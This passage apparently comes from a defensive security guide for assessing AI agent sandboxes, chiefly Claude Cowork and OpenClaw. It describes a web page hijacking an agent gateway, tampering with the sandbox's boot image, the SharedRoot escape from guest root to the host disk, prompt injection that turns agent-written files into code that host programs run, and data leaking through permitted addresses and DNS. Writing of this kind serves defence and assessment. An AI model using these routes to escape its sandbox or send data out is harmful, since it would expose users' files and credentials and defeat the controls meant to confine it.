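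Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) traces the flaw to the assumption that a connection from the same computer must come from the user's own tools. That holds for OpenClaw's command-line program and Mac app, but not for the browser, which also runs code from every site the user visits. The gateway used WebSockets, connections that stay open so both sides can send messages at any time. Browsers generally prevent a page from reading replies from another site's server but do not apply this rule to WebSockets, so any page could connect to the gateway without the user noticing.

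The page could try hundreds of passwords a second because the gateway exempted local connections from its limit on login attempts. It also neither counted nor recorded their failed attempts. Oasis estimated that trying a list of common passwords would take less than a second and a large dictionary a few minutes. The gateway normally asked the user to approve new devices, but it approved local ones automatically, so after a successful guess the page became a trusted device with administrator rights over the agent.

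Oasis demonstrated the whole attack from an unrelated website, up to exchanging messages with the user's agent. It argues that for a developer with typical connections this amounts to full control of the workstation, because the agent can search private messages, copy files and run commands on registered devices. An attacker would gain much less from a gateway with few connections. Oasis also sells software for managing agents' access, so it has a commercial interest in emphasizing the worst case. Even so, an attacker who starts with only a web page gains a lot.

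The OpenClaw team rated the flaw as high severity and released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. To prevent this kind of flaw, a gateway should give local connections no special treatment. It should count failed logins wherever they come from, ask the user before accepting any new device, and check which site opened the connection. Browsers include that information when a page opens a WebSocket, so the gateway can refuse every site except its own control page.

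These repairs work against web pages, but several are less effective against a program on the same machine. Such a program can claim to come from any site, because only a browser is required to report the site truthfully. And if the user has to approve a new device by clicking a button, malware running in the user's account may be able to click it.

A random token is better than a password because nobody can guess it, but an attacker may still steal it. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes an earlier flaw that the security company DepthFirst discovered in late January 2026. One click by the user allowed a malicious website to obtain the gateway's token and take full control. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, about a month before the ClawJacked fix. An assessor who finds a strong token should also check where the product stores it and which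 programs or pages can make the product send it.

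## Checking the files and helper programs the sandbox depends on

An attacker who cannot send commands to a running sandbox may still be able to change the files used to start the next one. Each time Cowork's local virtual machine starts, the desktop app rebuilds it from files on the host's disk, and the hypervisor runs whatever those files contain.

The largest part is the root image, a single file that holds the guest's operating system. It is 10 GB on a Mac, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*. Two other files hold the guest's kernel and the initrd, a set of programs that the kernel runs before it opens the root image. A program called sandbox-helper, which probably restricts the session's processes, is also updated at each start. The app reads its settings to decide which folders and network addresses to allow.

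Cowork formats the disk for a session's working files whenever the virtual machine starts, which removes anything an earlier session left there. But it reuses the root image, so a change to that image affects every later virtual machine until the app replaces the file.

In the government edition, the app downloads the image when a session starts, unless the agency uses an offline installer that includes it. Anthropic says the app keeps its data in a folder that only the user can open. This keeps out other ordinary accounts but not malware running under the user's own account.

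### Hashes, signatures and the time of the check

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file's contents. With a secure method such as SHA-256, even a tiny change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. To check a file, a program computes its hash and compares it with a reference value, the hash that the correct file should have.

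A digital signature lets the program check a file without knowing its hash in advance. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret private key. The program holds the matching public key and uses it to confirm that the publisher approved exactly this file. It can therefore accept images that the publisher makes after releasing the app.

Either check verifies the file only at that moment. A check at download detects a damaged transfer or a file swapped on the way, but not a change that a program on the computer makes the next day. To stop an attacker already on the host, the check has to happen when the sandbox uses the file, and the attacker must not be able to change the file between the check and the use.

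### An unchecked root image on macOS

Cowork on macOS checked its root image only at download. *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), an advisory from Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), confirms the flaw in Claude Desktop versions 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0 and credits Todd Manning with discovering it. An attacker needed only to run code as the user, whose account could write to the image.

Before each start, the app checked that the image existed, that a small marker file existed beside it, and that the marker contained the expected string. This string was a Git commit identifier, which labels one saved state of a project's source code, and it recorded which version of the image the app had installed. It did not depend on the image's current contents, so the check would still pass if an attacker modified the image. A commit identifier is a hash of source code, not of the image, but a reviewer could easily have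 mistaken the comparison for an integrity check.

The app computed a real hash of the compressed image when downloading it, but never checked the image after unpacking it.

On 13 April 2026, Manning tested version 1.1617.0 by adding a harmless text file to the image and starting Cowork. The virtual machine started normally, the app did not report an error or download a clean copy, and the file was readable from inside the session. In a further test, Manning added a background service that gave root access to the running virtual machine.

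An attacker who did the same would have code running in the guest at every start until an update replaced the image. AHA! says this code could reach the folders the user attached and the session's tokens, while the app's log still showed a normal start. Elastic, which sells endpoint detection software, takes a more modest view. Its published detection rule, *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* (2026), says the change "does not grant new privileges" and treats it as a way of hiding after a break-in.

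Elastic is right that the malware gains no privileges on the host, where it starts and ends with the user's rights. It mainly gains concealment. On macOS it may also gain a little access, because the system can refuse malware access to the Documents folder, but an altered guest receives that folder as soon as the user attaches it to a task.

An altered image also weakens Cowork's protections against attacks from inside. The guest enforces four of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms and runs the proxy that blocks uploads to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic had a good reason to put the proxy there, since only the guest can identify which requests come from its own session, but this fix therefore depends on an unaltered image. Whoever controls the image could leave out the proxy and the guest's other protections, so that only the limits enforced outside the guest would remain.

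### Whether Anthropic has fixed it

No public record shows that Anthropic has fixed this flaw. Manning presented the finding at an AHA! meeting on 30 April 2026, and the group reported it to Anthropic on 3 May but received no response. Manning described the research publicly at the Recon conference on 21 June, and the advisory followed two days later. Recon's summary of the talk, *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle* (2026), argues that Claude Desktop's design prioritizes some threats and ignores others.

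Vulnerability databases conflict on whether a fix exists for CVE-2026-7574. Rapid7 (2026) added an entry on 21 July that tells users to upgrade to a version later than 1.2278.0, which implies that a later version is safe, but the entry cites no advisory from Anthropic. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* (2026), the record in the US government's vulnerability database, names no fixed version. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-7574* (2026) said on 24 June that the vendor had provided no fix or workaround, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-7574* advises readers to watch for a patch.

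Rapid7 probably based its advice on the last version that AHA! had tested. That version was already old when the advisory came out. Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026) dates version 1.7196.0 to 12 May, and Anthropic released version 1.15200.0 on the day of the advisory. If every version after 1.2278.0 were safe, Anthropic would have fixed the flaw by 12 May at the latest, without telling the people who reported it.

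Later evidence suggests the opposite. Elastic's rule, created on 5 August and updated on 25 September, covers macOS and Windows and describes the files as user-writable and "not integrity-checked before boot". Anthropic's (2026) release notes for 5 to 23 June list no fix of this kind, although vendors often leave security changes out of such notes.

Elastic's account is the most specific and most recent, so the flaw probably remained open into the summer and affected Windows too. But Elastic does not name the versions it examined, and Claude Desktop has since moved to version 2. It is safer for anyone still using the local mode to assume that the image is unchecked until a test of the installed version shows otherwise.

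### A helper that ran with too many rights

The Windows flaw CVE-2026-44470, described in the worked example above, also began with a folder the user could alter. CoworkVMService, a background helper program with more rights than the user, created files as SYSTEM. A directory junction, a Windows feature that makes one folder lead to another, could redirect those files.

NVD's *CVE-2026-44470 Detail* lists two weaknesses, a failure to check links before using a file and poor management of privileges. The failure to check links would have done little harm in a program with the user's own rights, because the user could only have redirected it to folders they could already access. But the service had SYSTEM rights, so the same mistake gave an attacker a possible way to take control of the computer. Some trusted Windows programs act on files because they are in a folder that ordinary users cannot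 write to, so an attacker can benefit from being able to place a file there.

Anthropic had released the repaired version, 1.3834.0, by the time the public record of the flaw appeared on 13 May 2026. The GCVE database's copy of that record includes a same-day assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which lists no known exploitation. Anthropic fixed the flaw even though the attack, like Armadin's, required code already running on the host.

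The macOS flaw lets malware on the host get inside the sandbox by altering the root image, but gives it no more power over the host. The Windows flaw does give malware more power over the host, because it can redirect the sandbox's own helper program.

They also create a design conflict. A program with more rights than the user could protect the image from malware in the user's account, but every such program is a new target, and CoworkVMService shows how much damage one mistake in it can do. On macOS, an earlier analysis found that the app starts the virtual machine itself, so there is no such helper to attack, but the image also has no owner with more rights than the user. Anthropic's repair of the Windows flaw apparently left the files in the user's folder, since Elastic's September rule still checks for changes to them there.

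### Repairs and what they cost

**Hashing before each start.** AHA!'s advisory recommends computing the hash of the whole image each time and comparing it with the expected value. The delay is roughly

t = S / min(r, h),

where S is the size of the image, r is the disk's reading speed and h is the speed at which the processor computes the hash. Suppose the image is 10 GB and the processor can hash 2 GB per second. A fast laptop drive that reads 3 GB per second then gives a delay of about 5 seconds. An older solid-state drive at 0.5 GB per second needs 20 seconds, and a hard disk at 0.15 GB per second needs more than a minute. Anthropic moved Cowork to the cloud partly because the local virtual machine slowed people's computers, so even 5 seconds is a real cost.

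Malware in the user's account can set a file's modification date, so hashing the image only when that date has changed could miss tampering. A program could also change the image after it passes the check, and the virtual machine could then read the altered data because it keeps reading the image for as long as it runs.

**A read-only base.** Checking a hash of the whole image works only if ordinary use never changes the image. The app can attach the image to the virtual machine as read-only and write all changes to a separate layer, which could sit on the fresh session disk that Cowork already creates. When that layer is deleted, the user loses any software the agent installed. If the app keeps the layer to avoid this, someone could alter it, and no published hash would match it.

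A read-only setting limits only the guest. It stops code in one session from altering the next, but a program on the host can still edit the file, so this fix alone would not have prevented the macOS flaw.

The Linux kernel's dm-verity feature checks data as the system reads it. A publisher divides the image into small blocks, usually of 4 KB, and hashes each one. It then groups the hashes into blocks and hashes those, repeating until a single root hash remains. Changing any block changes the root hash. When the guest reads a block, its kernel recomputes the hashes from that block up to the root and refuses the data if they do not match.

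A 10 GB image has about 2.4 million blocks. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 fit in a block, and four layers of hashes are enough to reach the top. All the hashes together take about 79 MB, less than 1% of the image. The kernel keeps recently checked hashes in memory, so most reads need little extra work. The virtual machine can start without reading the whole image, and if a block changes while the machine is running, the check fails the next time the guest reads that block from disk. The image has to be read-only, and the vendor has to produce new hashes for every release.

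The guest's kernel does the dm-verity checking, so an attacker who can replace the kernel can remove the check. Elastic's rule lists the initrd as the main target of a published demonstration, and Elastic says that replacing the kernel or the root image gives full control of the guest. Protecting only the root image with dm-verity would therefore leave the kernel and initrd, which are easier targets, open to attack.

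**Verified start-up.** The usual solution is a chain in which each stage checks the next before handing over control. Kicksecure's *Verified Boot* describes this chain on a physical computer, where it runs from a root of trust in the hardware through the firmware, the bootloader and the kernel. If any check fails, the start-up stops.

A virtual machine has no hardware of its own to start the checks, so the host program that launches it has to check the kernel, the initrd and the root hash before passing them to the hypervisor. Hashing these files should add little delay because they are much smaller than the root image, which dm-verity can check. The laptop's own Secure Boot checks the host's start-up software but not disk images in a user's folder, so an assessor should not accept it as evidence that the sandbox's image is intact.

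Encrypting the start-up files does not remove the need to check them. In *Streamlining secure boot for 26.10*, a discussion on Ubuntu's developer forum, one contributor explains that an attacker can leave the encrypted files alone and redirect an earlier, unencrypted stage to load a malicious initrd instead. The contributor proposes that the bootloader accept only a signed initrd.

If the app contains the vendor's public key, it can check the signature on a virtual machine image, so the vendor can publish a new image without updating the app. The vendor has to guard the private key, since anyone who steals it can sign a malicious image. Old images, like old releases of the app, still have valid signatures, so the app needs a minimum acceptable version, stored where the attacker cannot lower it. Companies that run their own security sensor inside the virtual machine need the same protection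 for the sensor's files.

**Protected storage.** The product can keep the image in a folder that only administrators or a dedicated account can change. Malware in the user's account could then read the image but not alter it, so it could not swap in another image between the check and its use. This requires a privileged installation and a privileged program to handle updates. That program must verify the vendor's signature itself before it stores a new image. If it copies whatever file the user's app hands over, malware could get its own image into the protected folder.

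**Helpers with fewer rights.** A service like CoworkVMService may need high privileges to start a virtual machine, but not to create a file in the user's folder. Windows lets a service perform an operation with the rights of the user who called it. If the service had created the file this way, a redirected folder would have led only to places where the user could already write. The vendor can also split the service, so that a small part with high privileges starts the virtual machine and a larger part with few privileges handles files. This takes more engineering work and adds another connection between programs, where callers must be checked.

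The service must also avoid acting on folders that less privileged users control. Checking for a junction first only partly solves this, because the user might swap the folder just after the check. Anthropic learned from shared folders to find out where a link leads before deciding whether to allow the path. A privileged helper needs to do the same for the product's own files, and it must act on the same folder it checked.

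Companies that cannot change the product can use Elastic's rule, which raises an alert when any program other than Claude Desktop modifies the start-up files. The alert comes after the tampering, so the rule cannot prevent it. Elastic advises treating an alert as evidence that an attacker was already on the computer.

### Who holds the reference value

A check protects against malware in the user's account only if that malware cannot change the reference value. AHA!'s advisory suggests storing the image's hash in the existing marker file or in another file. The marker file is a poor choice because an attacker who can write to the image can also write to the marker. The old check's expected string was built into the app, and a hash of the image's contents stored there would be much harder to replace.

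| Where the reference value is | What malware in the user's account can still do |
|---|---|
| In a file beside the image | Replace the image and the value together |
| In the signed desktop app | Change the image after the check, or interfere with the running app |
| In a service under another account, with the image in the user's folder | Change the image after the check, unless the guest checks each block |
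| In a service that also keeps the image in its own folder | Nothing to either, unless the service has a flaw |

The second row depends on the user being unable to modify the app's files. If the user can write to the app's folder, malware may be able to change the value in the app or remove the comparison. Operating systems differ in how well they protect a signed app against this, and malware on Windows can often alter the memory of other programs running under the same account. The comparison code therefore needs the same protection as the value.

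On Windows, the service already runs under a stronger account, so it is the natural place to store the hash and check the image against it. On macOS, keeping a content hash in the signed app seems a reasonable first step, because hashing the image and using dm-verity would not require a new privileged helper. Checking the hash would stop simple changes to the image on disk, but not an attacker who could take over the app. None of these arrangements works against an attacker with administrator rights or control of the host's kernel, who can change the hash or the check.

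### Settings have no single correct value

Settings also affect the next sandbox, but a vendor cannot publish a hash for them because users and companies choose them. An assessor instead needs to know who can change each one. A company can set some of Cowork's limits through device management, which IT departments use to configure computers remotely. As with the network policy, only the values that the user cannot change withstand malware in the user's account.

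Pluto Security found 174 feature flags, which let Anthropic turn functions on and off remotely, in a settings file inside the virtual machine. Some affected security, such as those controlling the warnings before destructive commands. An assessor should find out whether the product relies on the stored flags or checks them against Anthropic's server, and what it does when the server is unreachable. A safe design would then fall back to the stricter setting, even if that occasionally turns off a feature the user is entitled to.

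## Checking what the sandbox shares with the host

An attacker who gains control inside a sandbox can use whatever the sandbox shares with the host. This is true whether hostile code started there after a prompt injection or someone already on the host entered through the control channel or an altered root image. The attacker can use the folders visible in the guest, any credentials stored there and the network addresses the guest is allowed to contact. The attacker can also leave files that programs on the host will later open or run.

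An assessor should list what the sandbox shares with the host as seen by guest root, because a session's ordinary account may see much less. In Cowork, guest root could see the user's entire disk, but the session's account could not.

### SharedRoot

On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI published SharedRoot, an escape from Cowork's virtual machine. They tested Cowork's local mode on a Mac. The Hacker News reports that they connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. The agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without a permission prompt.

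The desktop app runs as the Mac's logged-in user. Inside the guest, each session runs under its own unprivileged account, and a service called coworkd gives it the folders the user attached. But the guest also received the Mac's whole disk, readable and writable, in a place only guest root could see. The disk was therefore safe only as long as no session became root.

The researchers became root through CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the Linux kernel code that edits network packets. Using that code requires network administration rights, which a session's account lacks. However, Linux can let an ordinary user hold such rights inside a private environment called a user namespace, and Cowork's filter on requests to the guest's kernel allowed the session to create one. According to SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), the flaw then let the session alter data that a more privileged program in the guest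 later ran.

The attack escaped the guest through the shared disk, an opening Anthropic had built, without breaking the hypervisor. It gave the researchers the logged-in user's rights on the Mac, which were enough to reach login keys and cloud credentials, but not administrator rights.

Linux's developers scored the kernel flaw 7.8 out of 10, and Ubuntu scored it 6.7. Both scores are for an ordinary account becoming root on a Linux machine. In Cowork, the same step also gave access to the user's Mac, so an assessor relying on either score would have underestimated the damage.

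Accomplish recommended changes that would make guest root harder to reach, such as denying user namespaces to ordinary accounts, tightening the filter and stopping the kernel from loading unused modules on demand. It also recommended sharing only the attached folders, or at least making the whole-disk share read-only. Oren Yomtov, its principal security researcher, argues that patching alone leaves the vendor "structurally one bug behind", because flaws of this type regularly appear in the same part of Linux.

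For inward attacks too, sharing less with the guest matters more than patching the kernel, because an attacker can become guest root without a kernel flaw by commanding the sandbox's service or changing its image. Making the whole disk read-only would help only partly, since guest root could still copy the user's keys.

Armadin gained guest root from the host on Windows, while Accomplish tested only macOS. SOCRadar notes that the researchers did not establish whether SharedRoot works on Windows. Nobody has therefore demonstrated a single attack that combines the two findings.

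### Anthropic's description of the shared folders

In May 2026, two months before SharedRoot, Anthropic wrote that Cowork's guest received the user's chosen workspace and the .claude folder, which holds settings for its agents, and that "nothing else on the host is visible". Accomplish's findings about what the guest could access were quite different.

Anthropic was describing Cowork's first version, so the sharing may have changed when the company moved the agent loop to the host. Or the description may have been accurate for a session's own account but wrong for guest root. The logs that Pluto Security examined are consistent with this second explanation. They show the app asking the user to approve each folder and then placing it in the session's own directory, as it would if the folders came from a wider share that the session could not see.

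Anthropic may have chosen the wider share for convenience. Users can attach folders while the virtual machine is running, and several sessions can use the same one. If the whole disk is already shared, the guest's service can give a session another folder without changing the machine's configuration. Anthropic has not given its reasons, so this is a guess.

Whichever explanation is right, the shared disk also weakens Anthropic's argument for moving the agent loop, which was that the virtual machine still confined the model's code. On macOS in July, that confinement depended on the guest kernel preventing sessions from gaining root access.

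### Whether Anthropic fixed SharedRoot

The press accounts contradict themselves on whether the issue was fixed. The Hacker News says that about 500,000 macOS users running local sessions were affected "prior to it being patched", but also that Anthropic closed the report without issuing a fix. The Next Web refers to a time before the issue "was addressed" but also reports no direct fix.

The contradiction disappears when the kernel flaw, the shared disk and the place where Cowork runs are treated separately. Linux developers and distributors are responsible for fixing the kernel flaw. Cowork's guest runs Ubuntu, which on 21 July still listed several kernel branches as vulnerable or awaiting a fix. The shared disk is Anthropic's responsibility, and the company has announced no change to it. But Anthropic now runs sessions in the cloud by default, where the escape did not appear to work. TechRadar's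 *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* describes the problem as partially mitigated.

Anthropic's documentation also suggests this. The June version, *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, describes a virtual machine on each user's device. The October version adds cloud sessions as the default but describes the local virtual machine in almost the same words and does not mention narrower file sharing.

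There is no public evidence that Anthropic has fixed the local mode. The move to the cloud has protected most people on individual plans, so those still exposed are mainly organisations that still use the local mode.

Anthropic could have changed the share without announcing it. Nobody has published a list of affected versions, so a company cannot tell from the app's version number whether it is affected. SOCRadar advises checking which kernel the guest is running. An up-to-date kernel rules out this route to guest root, but an assessor still has to check the shared disk to learn what guest root can see. SOCRadar found no confirmed use of SharedRoot by real attackers.

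### What the shared disk adds for malware on the host

An attacker who controls only a document that the agent reads gains a lot from SharedRoot. If the document can get hostile code to run in the session, the attacker can read the user's files. SOCRadar points out that the published research does not establish one particular way of delivering that code.

Malware already running as the user may gain nothing. Let M be the set of files that the malware can open by itself, and A the set that the Claude Desktop app can open. If the malware becomes guest root and the guest has the whole disk, the most it can gain is

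A − M,

that is, files that the app can open and the malware cannot. Both programs run under the same account, so the two sets are normally identical and the difference is empty.

macOS can make the sets differ, because it grants access to some folders program by program. Suppose the user has allowed Claude Desktop to open the Documents folder but has never given the malware that permission. Documents is then in A but not in M. If the whole disk is visible in the guest, the malware would not have to wait for the user to attach Documents to a task.

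This inference holds only if the app has the permission, macOS treats the guest's file requests as the app's own, and the malware can become guest root on a Mac. The last condition is plausible, since Manning's altered image gave root access to the running virtual machine on macOS in versions up to 1.2278.0. But neither The Hacker News nor SOCRadar reports a test of the macOS permissions, and nobody has shown the altered image and the shared disk working together.

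The shared disk could also help an attacker hide, because security software on the host would attribute the file access to Cowork instead of an unfamiliar program. However, file access on the host is easier to notice than activity that stays inside the virtual machine. SOCRadar recommends watching for Cowork-related processes that change files outside the attached folders, particularly login keys, browser profiles and the scripts that run when a command line opens.

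### Limits that work only inside the guest

Other sandboxes have had similar problems with shared folders. Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in virtual machines, lets the operator attach a folder as read-only. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) explains that the product applied this limit only inside the guest. The host had shared the folder without restriction, so code in the sandbox could write to it by another path without guest root.

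The same reasoning applies to Cowork's read-only folders. If guest root has write access to the whole disk, it can also write to folders the user attached as read-only. A read-only setting is reliable only if the host blocks the writes.

Shared folders also let guest code influence what the host does with a path. stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists a September 2026 flaw in the relay that connects guest programs to local services on the host. The relay checked that a service's address was inside the shared workspace, then looked the address up again when it connected. Between the two steps, a hostile guest could replace a folder with a link and direct the host to a service outside the workspace. In a similar earlier flaw, Cowork's Windows service created files in a folder without checking that the folder was real.

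Accomplish did not examine Windows, but Anthropic's documentation for customers of other model providers suggests that an assessor should check it too. Shell commands can use an attached folder on a network drive if the drive was connected when the sandbox started, but if the user connects it later, the sandbox has to restart first. The sandbox therefore seems to fix at least some of its shares at the start, perhaps before the user has chosen a folder. This doesn't show that guest root can see whole drives on Windows.

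Cowork's cloud sessions avoid this problem because they share no disk with the host. When a session needs a local file, it requests it through the desktop app, which allows access only to connected folders and checks each request against the user's permissions. An attacker with full control of the cloud sandbox would still have to get past those checks to reach anything else on the computer. However, Anthropic notes that its servers process any local file the agent opens.

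### Files that host programs run later

Even a correctly limited folder can provide a way out of the sandbox if the agent can write to it. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 20 July 2026) summarises seven findings by the company Pillar Security in four coding products: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. It reports that in almost every case the agent stayed within its rules, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or relied on what the agent had written.

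| Product | How the boundary failed | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The agent changed the copy of Python in a project, and an editor extension outside the sandbox started it | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules protected Git's data folder by its usual name, but Git accepts other names | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Hooks in a project's .claude folder ran outside the sandbox | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
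| Antigravity | The agent wrote a task file that the editor later ran by itself | Accepted, but downgraded as hard to exploit |
| Antigravity | The macOS sandbox allowed everything that its rules did not forbid | Accepted, but downgraded as hard to exploit |
| Codex CLI | The product judged a command safe by its name, although its arguments could change what it did | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's background service, which runs outside the sandbox with more rights | Fixed |

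The first four rows are examples of files that a host program later runs. Tools act automatically on many files in a software project. For example, an editor may start a project's copy of Python to inspect it, and Git, which tracks changes to code, may start a helper program named in its own data. Developers once wrote most of these files themselves, but now an agent can write them, and the editor treats them the same way.

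The Cursor hook also shows that one vendor's program can run a file that another vendor's agent wrote. Claude Code keeps a project's settings in the .claude folder, but Cursor ran hooks from it too. An assessor therefore has to consider every program that opens a shared folder, as well as the agent product.

The other three findings have different causes. An agent with access to Docker's background service can use it to do things that the sandbox forbids the agent to do directly. Sandboxing the agent's process doesn't prevent this, and many developers' computers run several such services. In the Codex case, a Git command that normally displays information could also write files or start other programs, depending on its arguments.

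Google downgraded the Antigravity findings on the grounds that an attacker would have to trick the user or get the user to trust a hostile project. That is fair as a judgment of likelihood. An attacker who controls the project also gains less from the agent, because they could have put the dangerous file there directly. The attacker gains most from the agent when the user already trusts the project and the attacker controls only text that the agent reads, such as a web page or a bug report. The agent can then turn that text into a file that runs with the user's rights.

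Malware running in the user's own account gains almost nothing from these routes, because it can edit the same project files and use most of the same services without an agent.

Pillar tested coding tools, not Cowork, but a virtual machine offers no special protection against this kind of attack. Cowork's guest can change files in any writable attached folder. If that folder is a software project and the user later opens it in an editor on the host, the editor may run what the guest wrote. Cowork's option to forbid deletion does not prevent this, since the attacker only needs to add or change a file.

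Cohen and colleagues recommend that products ask for approval before an agent creates or changes files that trigger programs on the host. This would stop some attacks, but users approve most requests, and the Git finding shows how a list of protected names can miss an equivalent file. The researchers also recommend running helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. This is a stronger fix because it doesn't depend on recognising every dangerous file, but it would break helpers that need wider access.

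A third recommendation is to record whether the user, the original project or the agent created each file. Security software could then raise an alert when a program outside the sandbox runs something the agent wrote. Pillar sells a product that does this, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. Even so, all five fixes and both of Google's decisions imply that the underlying findings were valid.

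### Permitted addresses as a way out

A sandbox that shares no dangerous folders with the host can still send data out through any address it is allowed to contact. In the upload attack on Cowork described earlier, the user's files left through Anthropic's address, which the outbound network filter permitted.

Anthropic concluded that permitting an address also permits every function available there. Because its own address was permitted, the guest could upload files to any account whose key it held. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that checks whose account a request uses by accepting only the session's own token. The proxy also removes one way the guest could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

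Anthropic put the check in the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program. That rules out a check on the servers, but not one on the host. A host program that handles the virtual machine's connections can identify their source, so it could discard any key the guest supplies and add the session's token itself. The guest would then never need to hold the token.

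Anthropic's account is more likely to be right than Pluto Security's, which says that the proxy runs on the host. Pluto Security's evidence comes from the log of coworkd, a service in the guest, and the proxy's certificates carry that service's name. An attacker with guest root could therefore probably get around the check.

The repair covers only Anthropic's address. Pluto found that the proxy left connections to GitHub and the public Python and JavaScript package registries encrypted and checked only their destination. If an attacker's key for one of those services can authorise an upload, the filter cannot detect whose account receives the data. No published test of Cowork shows such an upload, but the weakness is the same. The simplest defence is to permit fewer addresses, and Anthropic disables network access by default for Enterprise organisations.

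An assessor should also ask whether the guest still needs access to Anthropic's address. Anthropic defended allowing it by saying that Cowork cannot work without calling the model. That was clearly true when the agent loop ran in the guest, but the loop now runs on the host.

A sandbox can also leak data through name lookups. Before a program connects to a website, it uses the domain name system (DNS) to translate the site's name into a numerical address. The lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so a program can send out data by hiding it in the name it looks up. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) describes how Docker Sandboxes applied its list of permitted addresses to web traffic but forwarded every name lookup to the host. Code in the sandbox could therefore send out data without connecting to any forbidden site.

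Pluto found that ordinary sessions in Cowork could not look up names directly, since the proxy did it for them. This is a better design, provided the proxy checks each name against the list before looking it up.

Malware running as the user has its own network access, so it doesn't need any of these routes to send data out. Using one would let it send traffic that appears to come from Cowork and goes to an address the company expects. On a network that lets only approved programs reach the internet, the malware might also gain internet access it didn't have.

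### Which protections survive guest root

Anthropic says two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms work outside the guest's kernel. One is presumably the hypervisor, and the other may be the network filter, which Pluto found on the host. If Anthropic instead meant the choice of folders, SharedRoot contradicts its claim, at least on macOS in July.

| Protection | Where it works | After an attacker gains guest root |
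|---|---|---|
| Separate memory and kernel | Hypervisor, on the host | Holds |
| Credentials kept in the host's protected store | Host | Holds for those credentials, but not for key files in a shared folder |
| List of permitted addresses | Host on macOS, according to Pluto Security | Probably holds on macOS, but needs a test |
| Choice of attached folders | Guest, as SharedRoot showed on macOS | Failed in July 2026 |
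| Token check on Anthropic's address | Guest, according to Anthropic | Probably fails |
| Limits on requests to the guest's kernel | Guest | Fails |
| Separate Linux account for each session | Guest | Fails |

The entry for permitted addresses is uncertain because the sources conflict. Anthropic's architecture page says that the virtual machine "enforces its own network egress filtering", which could mean that either the guest or the surrounding product does the filtering. Pluto tested the filter from an ordinary session and found no firewall rules inside the guest, so if the host did not filter traffic, nothing in the guest would stop root. SiliconANGLE reports that Armadin switched the filter off on Windows with a setting that the service passed to the guest. An assessor should therefore repeat the network test as guest root on each operating system.

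The table shows only what an attacker inside the guest can do. An attacker who controls the desktop app can change what the host shares or permits, so even the protections on the host depend on the app and its settings being intact.

### Checklist

1. List every folder and drive visible to guest root, and compare the list with the folders the user attached. Treat anything extra as a finding, even if ordinary sessions cannot see it.
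2. Attach a folder made for the task instead of a whole home or projects folder. On managed computers, set the permitted folders centrally. Anthropic warns that marking a home folder read-only stops changes in Cowork but not in the app's separate Code sessions.
3. Make a folder read-only if the task only needs to read it. Then try to write to it as guest root and confirm that the host refuses.
4. Keep credentials out of the guest. Search attached folders for key files and for passwords saved in project settings. Where the guest needs a token, find out what it can do, when it expires and whether the company can revoke it. Check replies from the host as well, since one Docker Sandboxes flaw returned the user's login tokens to the sandbox after a sign-in.
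5. Enforce the network rule outside the guest, where guest root cannot change it. It should cover name lookups and private addresses on the company's network, which Anthropic's cloud sandboxes cannot reach. For each permitted address, ask whether someone could receive data there using their own account.
6. Find out which local services on the host the guest can contact, and block those it doesn't need. Docker's background service deserves particular care because it can start programs outside the sandbox.
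7. For each writable folder, identify the programs on the host that act on its files without being asked. Review the agent's changes before opening the folder in an editor, or use an editor with automatic tasks and extensions turned off.

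## Deciding whether a local attack counts as a vulnerability

Three of the published attacks on Cowork begin with code already running on the user's computer. Anthropic fixed one of the flaws they exploit, the file-creation flaw in the Windows service (CVE-2026-44470). It declined Armadin's report on the control channel and, according to AHA!, never replied to the report on the unchecked root image (CVE-2026-7574).

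When a vendor accepts a report as a vulnerability, it normally releases a fix and an advisory that names the affected versions. When the vendor declines, customers may hear of the problem only from the researchers and cannot tell whether later versions still have it.

A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue, but it does not show that the vendor agrees the flaw is a vulnerability. AHA! has authority to issue these numbers and issued the one for the root image. GitHub issued the number for the Windows flaw, and the official record, MITRE's *Claude Desktop* (2026), cites Anthropic's advisory.

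### The vendors' argument

Anthropic's reported reason for declining Armadin's chain was that the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. Other vendors have explained the same position at more length.

The *Chrome Security FAQ*, from the open-source project behind Google's browser, Chromium, excludes attacks by anyone who can run software under the user's account. Such an attacker can alter the browser's files and settings and read all the user's data, so "nothing Chrome can do would provide a serious guarantee of defense". One example is a malicious library placed where Chrome will load it. Armadin used the same method to get into Anthropic's signed program.

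Programmers describe security reports that identify no real flaw with a line from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, in which Ford's escape plan "rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway". Microsoft's Raymond Chen used the line as the title of a series of posts about such reports. In *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That*, jpluimers (2025) writes that a vulnerability has to take the attacker from outside the hatchway to the inside. The post closest to Armadin's route, *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (Chen, 2013), is about giving other people write access to an application's folder. Chen warns, "You can't just let anybody into your safety bubble."

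OpenClaw's maintainers apply the rule to an AI agent. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, anyone who can change the gateway's files on the host counts as a trusted operator. People who do not trust each other should run separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts. The maintainers' published list of reports they close without action includes prompt injection that does not get past a policy, a login or a sandbox.

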